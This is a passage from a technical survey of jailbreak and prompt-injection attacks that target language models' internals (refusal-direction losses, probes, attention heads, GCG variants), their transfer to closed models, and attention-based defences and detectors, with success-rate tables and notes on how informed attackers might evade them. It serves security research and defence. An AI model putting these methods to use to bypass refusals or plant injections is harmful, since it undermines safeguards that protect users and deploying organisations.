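Suppose a head gives the request 40% of its attention, the request's vectors extend 5 units along r̂, and the other tokens contribute nothing. The head then adds 2 units of refusal. A suffix that takes 75% of the attention reduces the request's share to 10% and its contribution to 0.5. If the suffix's vectors extend 1 unit in the opposite direction, they add −0.75, for a total of −0.25.

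A loss on the refusal direction rewards a suffix for weakening that direction by any means, including by shifting attention, while a loss on attention rewards only the shift in attention. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes suppress the spread of the refusal direction between token positions. A suffix can therefore weaken refusal this way even when its loss measures only the model's output.

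### Aiming a token search at refusal

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) kept GCG's search but replaced its output-likelihood loss with one that pushes the activations' component along the refusal direction towards zero:

$$L = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|\,|P|}\sum_{l \in \Lambda}\sum_{p \in P}\big(h^l_p \cdot \hat r\big)^2$$

Here h is the activation at layer l and position p, Λ is the set of layers, and P is the set of positions. The attacker no longer has to write a target opening, but the loss does not reward a relevant answer. Attacks that use only an attention loss have the same weakness.

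Experiments on Llama-2-7B compared versions of the attack that covered a single layer and position, all layers, all positions, or both all layers and all positions. The last version worked better than the first, which has been taken as evidence that refusal is distributed across the model. The broader version could also have worked better because its loss gives the gradient more places to act, which makes the search easier. Larger models resisted both this attack and ordinary suffixes with the compute available.

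The same study introduces Soft-GCG, which searches over mixtures of token embeddings before choosing real tokens. It was 33 times faster than GCG and succeeded more often. Its loss measures only the output, so this gain came from a better search rather than from targeting the model's internals.

### One search with three internal targets

*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) compares three internal targets using the same search method, called Subspace Rerouting, which is adapted from GCG.

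The first target uses probes, linear classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether the request is harmful. The researchers trained them on 60 harmful instructions and harmless edited versions of them. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes were at least 95% accurate from the third layer on. The attack searches for a suffix that makes the probes classify a harmful request as harmless. The second target is the refusal direction, and the third is a group of four attention heads that appear to contribute to refusal.

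The table gives the success rate and the time in minutes. The baseline is nanoGCG, an improved version of GCG with an output loss.

| Model | Probes | Refusal direction | Attention heads | nanoGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91%, 0.1 min | 95%, 0.5 min | 94%, 3 min | 85%, 35 min |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88%, 0.3 min | 53%, 2 min | 14%, 14 min | 6%, 94 min |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80%, 1 min | 40%, 4 min | 28%, 16 min | 0%, 117 min |
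| Gemma2-2B | 84%, 4 min | 54%, 5 min | 34%, 12 min | 53%, 54 min |

Probes did best on three of the four models and were always fastest. The attention target did worst of the three internal targets on those three models, even though its success rates include repeated attempts. Its 94% success rate on Qwen2.5 is not informative, because random heads from the last layers worked about as well.

The times for nanoGCG are for one attempt, successful or not. The study also gives much larger figures, such as 5,610 minutes for Llama-3.2-1B, but these are probably in seconds, since one attempt on that model takes 94 minutes, or 5,640 seconds. Only 13 of 245 nanoGCG attempts on that model succeeded, so one success took about 30 hours on average. The probes are much faster, partly because each model run stops at the last layer used in the loss. Training them takes about 15 minutes but is needed only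 once per model.

The results for attention are weaker evidence than they seem. Winninger and colleagues tried two losses on the heads. One rewarded attention on the suffix, much as AttnGCG does, and the other made the heads' outputs smaller. The table reports the second, which they found slightly better, so it tests whether suppressing four heads defeats refusal, not whether redirecting their attention does. Srivastava and Panda found that removing up to 20 heads rarely changed a refusal, so the low success rates are not surprising. The loss also didn't reward the desired text, whereas AttnGCG and GCG-Hij reward both that text and attention.

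The gap between attacks on the probes and attacks on the refusal direction is harder to explain, because the probes' weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the refusal vector. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor loss for the refusal direction. That loss is lowest at a specific value along the direction and penalises overshooting it, while the probe loss falls with any movement towards the harmless side. The form of the loss may therefore matter as much as the target, as it did when image attacks worked better on attention logits than on attention weights.

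Targeting several layers also helped. With a three-token suffix on Llama-3.2-1B, a loss on one middle layer never succeeded. The activations crossed to the harmless side at that layer, but later layers moved them back. Adding a late layer raised the success rate to 54%, and using three layers raised it to 100%. This fits Cakar and colleagues' finding that a broader loss works better.

But crossing the boundary does not guarantee a useful answer. In one run, the suffix with the lowest loss failed while many with higher losses succeeded. Some suffixes also changed the meaning of the request, and Llama answered questions about bombs with cake recipes. Winninger and colleagues assessed replies with a keyword filter, a judge model and manual checks of unclear cases, so these replies should not have inflated the success rates.

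### When an attacker needs to change the input

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has little reason to search for a jailbreak suffix. Wang and colleagues point out in the AttnGCG study that attackers can work directly with the base model, which has had no safety training. Attackers can also fine-tune refusals away or edit the weights so that the model can't represent the refusal direction.

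Arditi and colleagues compared such an edit with GCG on 159 harmful requests. On Qwen 7B, the edited model complied with 79.2% of them, while GCG succeeded on 79.5% but needed a separate search for each request. On Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt, the edited model complied with 22.6%, compared with 34.5% for GCG. Without that prompt, the edited model complied with 79.9%. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave the prompt out.

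Attacks on the input matter more when someone other than the attacker runs the model. An attacker who writes a malicious web page, poisons a document or alters a picture cannot change the weights or system prompt of the victim's model. But if that model is open, the attacker can download a copy and optimise the input against it. ASTRA, Eyes-on-Me and Attention Hijacking all fit this situation, in which the user may have done nothing wrong.

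The attacker still has to know which model the victim uses, and the victim may have modified it. *Snare*, a 2026 study of defences against adversarial suffixes, found that suffixes transferred much less well between base models and copies fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the model. A company that has fine-tuned an open model may therefore be harder to attack than one that uses the original, although the study did not test whether this also holds for poisoned documents or images.

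### Transfer from open models to closed ones

An attacker who cannot read the target's weights can optimise an attack on an open model and hope that it transfers to the target. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes transfer between models from transfer to new prompts on the same model. An attack can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, AttnGCG's universal suffixes worked on most new requests, but its results on closed models were much weaker.

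Wang and colleagues generated adversarial suffixes against Llama-2-Chat-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and tested them on six closed models. The table shows success rates, as judged by GPT-4, averaged over the two source models.

| Target | GCG | AttnGCG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 25.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 62.5% | 68.5% |
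| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 preview | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| Average | 42.7% | 45.5% |

The averages depend heavily on the GPT-3.5 models. On the other two, AttnGCG gained about one point. On the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash, GCG succeeded 0.5% of the time and AttnGCG 1%, and Wang and colleagues say these rates are too low to support a conclusion. AttnGCG did at least as well as GCG in all 12 pairings of source and target, but all its suffixes came from only two source models.

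The instructions in Eyes-on-Me documents worked almost every time on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Chen and colleagues did not run a comparison on these models without the optimised tokens. They also tested the part aimed at the retriever on other retrievers, which selected it 86% to 100% of the time. However, bait about the right topic might have ranked highly even without being optimised with an attention loss.

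In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang and colleagues optimised image noise on open models and tested it on closed ones. They describe the results on commercial models as promising. Their abstract names GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but they tested the smaller GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attack's best-known figures come from transfer between two open models.

An attention loss may make an attack harder to transfer to other models, because the loss depends on the heads of one model. Attackers often improve transfer by optimising on several models at once. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) notes that gradient-based searches over several models usually require them all to share a tokenizer, which limits which models can be used. An attack on selected heads would also have to find suitable heads in each model.

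### Tests on newer closed models

Tests from 2026 show a steep fall in the transfer of optimised suffixes. With *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix made on Vicuna-7B succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rates remained low on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) compares several methods on two later models:

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
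|---|---|---|
| GCG-T, the transfer version of GCG | 31.3% | 0% |
| PAIR | 41.0% | 0% |
| TAP | 43.3% | 0% |
| Strongest version of the study's own attack | 46.7% | 18.7% |

PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the prompt and need no access to the target's weights, yet they did better than GCG-T on GPT-4.1. White-box access to a different model therefore gave GCG-T no advantage over them. Neither study includes AttnGCG or GCG-Hij, so it is unknown whether an attention term would help on these models.

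Attacks can also transfer without gradient search. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) evolved simulated conversations against the open model gpt-oss-120B, then replayed 40 of the most successful on closed models. Of these, 36 produced clearly harmful replies from GPT-4o mini, but only 7 did so from Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Altered images still fool some recent models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, describing a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) alters exercises to stop students from cheating with AI, using images optimised on six open models. GPT-5.4 Nano gave the researchers' chosen wrong answer to 13 questions it had previously answered correctly. Nano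 models gave the chosen answer more often than larger models from the same families.

Kwak and colleagues' attention-guided attack, whose loss has no attention term, also fooled recent closed models. Attention Hijacking, whose loss has one, rarely transferred. The two attacks have different goals, so this contrast does not show that the attention term prevented transfer. Adding an attention term to Kwak and colleagues' attack and trying both versions on the same closed models would test this directly.

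## Defences that act on attention

A defender who runs the model controls its whole computation and can therefore read or edit attention during inference, while an outside attacker controls only part of the input. Some defences change the attention logits before the softmax or scale down contributions after it. Detectors search the attention weights for signs of an attack without changing the computation.

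Any of these defences can look strong against prompts that an attacker optimised on an undefended model, because the attacker was not trying to evade the defence. In a harder test, the attacker knows about the defence and optimises new prompts against it.

### Suppressing the largest contributions

GCG suffixes act mainly through the chat-template tokens just before the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues used this finding to build a defence called hijacking suppression. It takes the contributions that tokens in the user's message make to the template tokens in every head, ranks them all by attention weight, and multiplies the top 1% by 0.1.

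If a suffix token receives 0.6 of a head's attention and is the only token in that head to reach the top 1%, the defence reduces its weight to 0.06. Because the scaling comes after the softmax, the head's weights then add up to 0.46 instead of 1. The defence needs no training and no knowledge of which tokens are adversarial, but it therefore also alters every ordinary prompt.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence on 1,500 GCG prompts, about 60% of which worked on each undefended model. They measured any loss in general performance with AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. All figures are percentages.

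| Model | GCG success, before | GCG success, after | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 | 56.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |

The losses on ordinary tasks are at most 2.2 points. Each is close to the margin of error, but all six comparisons show a loss, so performance probably does drop slightly. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can find one detail in a long document, which may depend on a few large attention weights.

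The suffixes came from searches on undefended models, so the results don't show how well suppression would work against suffixes found by searching on the defended model. Such a search would favour suffixes that spread their influence over many tokens, because fewer of their contributions would then reach the top 1%.

### Sharpening attention within the prompt

Hu and colleagues proposed attention sharpening as a response to attention slipping, the fall in attention on a harmful request during a jailbreak. The defence divides the logits of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1, then rescales the weights so that the prompt as a whole keeps its original attention mass M:

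$$\alpha'_i = M\,\frac{e^{b_i/T}}{\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} e^{b_j/T}}, \qquad \frac{\alpha'_i}{\alpha'_j} = \left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

If one token has twice the weight of another, a temperature of 0.5 makes the ratio 4, and a temperature of 0.2 makes it 32. Lowering the temperature therefore favours the tokens that already have the most weight, which may be the attacker's after a successful attack. Hu and colleagues argue that the defence helps either way. If the request gains attention, the model recognises the harm and refuses. If the attacker's text gains it, the model loses track of the request and writes something harmless. In the second case the defence works only by making the reply useless, and the results don't separate the two effects.

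The main test used four attack methods and included only jailbreaks that had worked on the undefended models. The table compares sharpening with two defences that alter the input. Token Highlighter uses gradients to find influential tokens and shrinks their embeddings, while SmoothLLM runs the model on 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model. Both columns are averages over four models.

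| Defence | Jailbreaks that still worked | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Token Highlighter did slightly better than sharpening on both measures, but it needs an extra gradient computation, while sharpening adds no model runs. Results also varied widely around the average, with 28% of the jailbreaks still working on Gemma2-9B and 75% on Mistral-7B. The baseline is 100% because of how Hu and colleagues selected the prompts. These models choose their words partly at random, so some of the prompts would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence.

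Hu and colleagues also ran GCG directly against the sharpened models. Its average success rate fell from 42% without the defence to 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. The weaker models benefited most. At 0.2, the success rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. Lower temperatures also reduced the win rate.

This test may understate what an informed attacker can do. If half of the 42% survived sharpening, as in the main test, an attacker who only reused old suffixes would succeed about 21% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different mixes of attacks and temperatures, but a search with full knowledge of the defence should clearly do better than reusing old suffixes. A sharper softmax has smaller gradients wherever one token dominates, which may have weakened GCG's search without making the model safer.

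### Robust training and robust averages

Older defences build robustness into the model, as in adversarial training, which exposes the model to attacks while it learns. In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2020) did this by adding harmful perturbations to the attention scores of recurrent text models during training. This prepares a model for shifts in attention but not for the changes in value vectors that occur when a token is actually altered.

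Other work changes the attention operation. Dynamic attention, a 2023 proposal by Shen and colleagues, masks or weakens the attention on a changing set of tokens. *ProTransformer* (Hou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a head's output is a weighted average, which is the point z with the smallest weighted squared distance to the value vectors. It replaces the square with a penalty ρ that grows more slowly for distant vectors:

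$$o = \arg\min_z \sum_j \alpha_j\,\|v_j - z\|^2 \quad\longrightarrow\quad o' = \arg\min_z \sum_j \alpha_j\,\rho\big(\|v_j - z\|\big)$$

An outlying value vector then has less influence on the output. Mu and Wagner (2021) used a related idea to defend against adversarial patches in images, with a self-attention layer that masks outlying tokens.

Robust averages have a weakness against attacks on attention, because they discount outliers reliably only while the outliers hold a minority of the weight. If an attacker's tokens take 75% of a head's attention and have value vectors similar to one another, the average will discount the genuine tokens as outliers.

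### Learned gates against prompt injection

*Heads of Security* describes a more recent defence that limits how much attention untrusted text can take. The software around the model labels every token. System prompts, user messages and the model's own words are usually trusted, while the output of tools such as web searches is untrusted. Chat-template tokens have a label of their own. Each head then has a learned gate for every pair of labels, and the gate scales a token's exponentiated logit before the weights are normalised:

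$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})\, e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_m \sigma(g_{c_i c_m})\, e^{b_{im}}}$$

Here c is a token's label, g is a learned number, and the sigmoid σ keeps the gate between 0 and 1. If all the gates are equal, they cancel and the head works as before.

Under the competition formula, a gate of 0.1 on injected tokens means an attacker must raise their logits by about 2.3 to regain the same share of attention, however many tokens the attacker uses. In the earlier example, 100 tokens have logit 0, and five injected tokens with logits of about 4.1 take 75% of the attention. The gate cuts the injected tokens' total weight before normalisation from 300 to 30, which reduces their share to 23%. To get back to 75%, they need logits of about 6.4.

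Training adjusts only the gates, of which there are 46,080 in Llama-3.3-70B. SecAlign++, the fine-tuning defence used for comparison, adjusts 349 million parameters in the same model. Both defences use the same kind of training examples as the original SecAlign.

In the black-box test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite injections until they worked. They trained separate attackers against the undefended model, each defended version and GPT-5.6 Luna, then tried every attacker on every version. The table shows the best attacker's success rate on 100 new goals.

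| Model | No defence | SecAlign++ | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The best attackers against the gated models had trained on SecAlign++. The attacker that trained on the gated version of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3% of the time, probably because it almost never succeeded during training and so had little to learn from. An attacker with a better starting point might succeed more often.

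In the white-box test, GPT-5.6 Sol revised a gradient-based attack over 50 rounds to defeat the gates on GPT-OSS-20B. The final attack still reached a 50% success rate on two benchmarks, but it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign++. The attack's success fits the formula, since a high enough logit can always offset a gate between 0 and 1, if the attacker can find tokens that produce such a logit.

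### What the gates cost

The gates barely reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3% without a defence, 54.8% with gates and 16.1% with SecAlign++, which often made the model answer one of the examples instead of the question.

The drawback is larger for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B against fixed injections on two agent benchmarks.

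| Benchmark and measure | No defence | SecAlign++ | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without an attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed without an attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn, attack success | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

On AgentDyn, the gates cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. Strict separation can interfere with tasks that require the model to follow instructions in outside content, such as installation steps, but the benchmark results don't establish that this caused the drop.

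Reducing attention to untrusted text uniformly across all heads works less well than using learned gates. On GPT-OSS-20B under attack in AgentDojo, the learned gates limited attack success to 1.1% while the model completed 59.6% of tasks. A uniform reduction with a similar completion rate, 60.8%, left attack success at 11.1%. A stronger uniform reduction lowered attack success to 1.5%, but completion fell to 50.8%.

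Most heads' gates reduce attention to untrusted text, but a minority raise it relative to trusted text, and these seem to help the model notice injections. In a test where GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and report any hidden instructions, it flagged 11.0% of injections without a defence, 28.2% with only the minority gates active, and 3.1% with all the gates active. The complete defence makes the model less likely to obey an injection, but also less likely to warn the user about it.

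The gates depend on correct labels from outside the model. They aren't meant to stop jailbreaks, since a user's own words count as trusted. They also need the pairwise logits of softmax attention, so they cannot work in linear attention layers like those that make up most of Kimi K3.

### Detecting injections from attention

*Attention Tracker* measures how much attention the last prompt token n pays to the original instruction I, averaged over a selected set of heads H:

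$$F = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H}\;\sum_{j\in I}\alpha^{lh}_{nj}$$

The defence flags an input if its focus score falls below a threshold. To choose the heads, the researchers generated 30 sentences, added a simple injection to each, and kept the heads whose attention on the instruction fell by a wide and consistent margin. On Llama-3-8B, this left roughly three of the 1,024 heads (about 0.3%).

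The usual measure for detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean input. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Attention Tracker* scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on five models and two datasets. Using all of Llama-3-8B's attention heads instead of the selected few reduced its score on one dataset from 0.99 to 0.82.

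The method did much worse on agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested it in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* and measured an average AUROC of 0.57 on AgentDojo, close to guessing. AgentDojo's injections sit inside long, structured tool outputs, and the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. The exact figure is uncertain because the sample had only 51 inputs, but the method's AUROC was also only 0.72 on InjecAgent, a larger benchmark of agents with tools.

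Part of the problem is the assumption that an injection always draws attention away from the instruction. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of heads paid relatively more attention to the instruction when an AgentDojo input contained an attack. *Attention Tracker* discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, uses every head and gives each a positive or negative weight according to how its score shifts under attack:

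$$w^{lh} \approx \frac{\mu^{lh}_{\text{attack}} - \mu^{lh}_{\text{clean}}}{\mathrm{var}^{lh}_{\text{attack}} + \mathrm{var}^{lh}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here μ is the head's average focus score. AttnDA reached 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on other AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on different datasets, so a company would need training examples from its own application. Both methods currently store complete attention tables, which raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. Storing only the last token's attention would avoid most of this increase.

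### Which injections to block, and what to remove

An injection that the model would have ignored does no harm, but a detector may still reject the whole input. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two linear classifiers that use the balance of attention between instruction and data in each head. One predicts whether an injection is present and the other whether it will work. The system rejects an input only if both predictions are positive.

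The test used Qwen3-8B on a sentiment classification task. Under the most basic instruction, 322 of 500 injections failed without any defence. *Attention Tracker* rejected all 322. BASIS rejected 12.4% of them, but it let 1.6% of the 500 injections succeed. Under the instruction that was easiest to attack, BASIS cut successful attacks from 53% to 3.8%.

The classifier that detects injections and the one that predicts whether they succeed relied on largely different heads. About 10 heads were enough to detect an injection in Qwen3-8B, but predicting whether it would succeed typically took 100 to 300. This is further evidence that a visible shift in attention and a successful attack are separate events.

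*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao et al., 2025) introduces Rennervate, which tries to remove injected words from the input and keep the rest. A small neural network estimates whether each input token belongs to an injection, using the attention that token receives from up to 32 tokens of the model's response. The system then deletes the flagged text.

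Rennervate distinguished clean inputs from attacked ones with 97.9% to 99.6% accuracy on five models. It cut the success rate of fixed-template injections from 61–86% to at most 0.2%. Answers based on the cleaned text won 44% to 47% of comparisons with answers based on the uninjected text, where 50% would mean no loss. *Attention Tracker* was 83.2% accurate in the same tests on Llama-3-8B but nearly perfect in the tests of BASIS, so a detector's ranking depends heavily on the data.

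A detector with high accuracy can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. On Llama-3-8B, Rennervate flagged 0.84% of clean inputs. At that rate, if one document in 1,000 contained an injection, about nine in ten alarms would be false. After a false alarm, deleting a few words does less harm than rejecting the whole document.

### Detectors and informed attackers

An attacker who knows the detector can search for an injection that works and also keeps the detector's score normal. *Attention Tracker* may be especially vulnerable because it averages a handful of heads that anyone with the model can identify. Its published evaluation used existing attack datasets. Kawasaki and Lee also used existing datasets, one of which came from a contest where people adapted their attacks to a simulated email assistant, but not to these detectors.

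Qin and colleagues gave attackers access to their classifiers' scores and report that BASIS was still good at blocking injections that would otherwise have succeeded. Zhong and colleagues report that Rennervate withstood attackers who adapted to it, including some with white-box access. These results are encouraging, but both come from the teams that designed the defences, who may not have searched for weaknesses as hard as an outside attacker would.

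*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tests detectors on injections that failed at first and then succeeded after revision, 53 of them for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. The attacker revised them using only the target model's behaviour and never saw a detector's score. The test therefore shows whether a detector can handle more effective injections, but not whether an attacker can deliberately evade it.

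### Attacks with a different attention pattern

Even an attacker who knows nothing about the defence may avoid it by using another kind of attack. Hijacking suppression relies on the fact that GCG suffixes dominate the template tokens unusually strongly. A handwritten jailbreak may spread its influence over many ordinary words, so no single word stands out enough for suppression to remove it.

Adversarial prefixes may work differently, by changing the vectors of the request that follows. Hijacking suppression doesn't alter attention between words of the user's message, so it wouldn't prevent this. It would still weaken the altered request's largest contributions to the template tokens, which might stop the jailbreak or instead weaken the cues for refusal.

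*Attention Tracker* treats attention to the original instruction as a good sign, but this can be misleading if an application puts the data before the instruction. An injection in the data can then change the instruction's own vectors, and the last token could pick up the attacker's influence while attending to the instruction as usual. Learned gates are less vulnerable because, in every layer, they limit attention to untrusted text from all later trusted tokens, including those in the instruction.

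The visual jailbreak VAE-JB raised attention on the prefix instead of lowering it as expected, so a detector that flags low attention there would have rated VAE-JB's images safer than clean ones.
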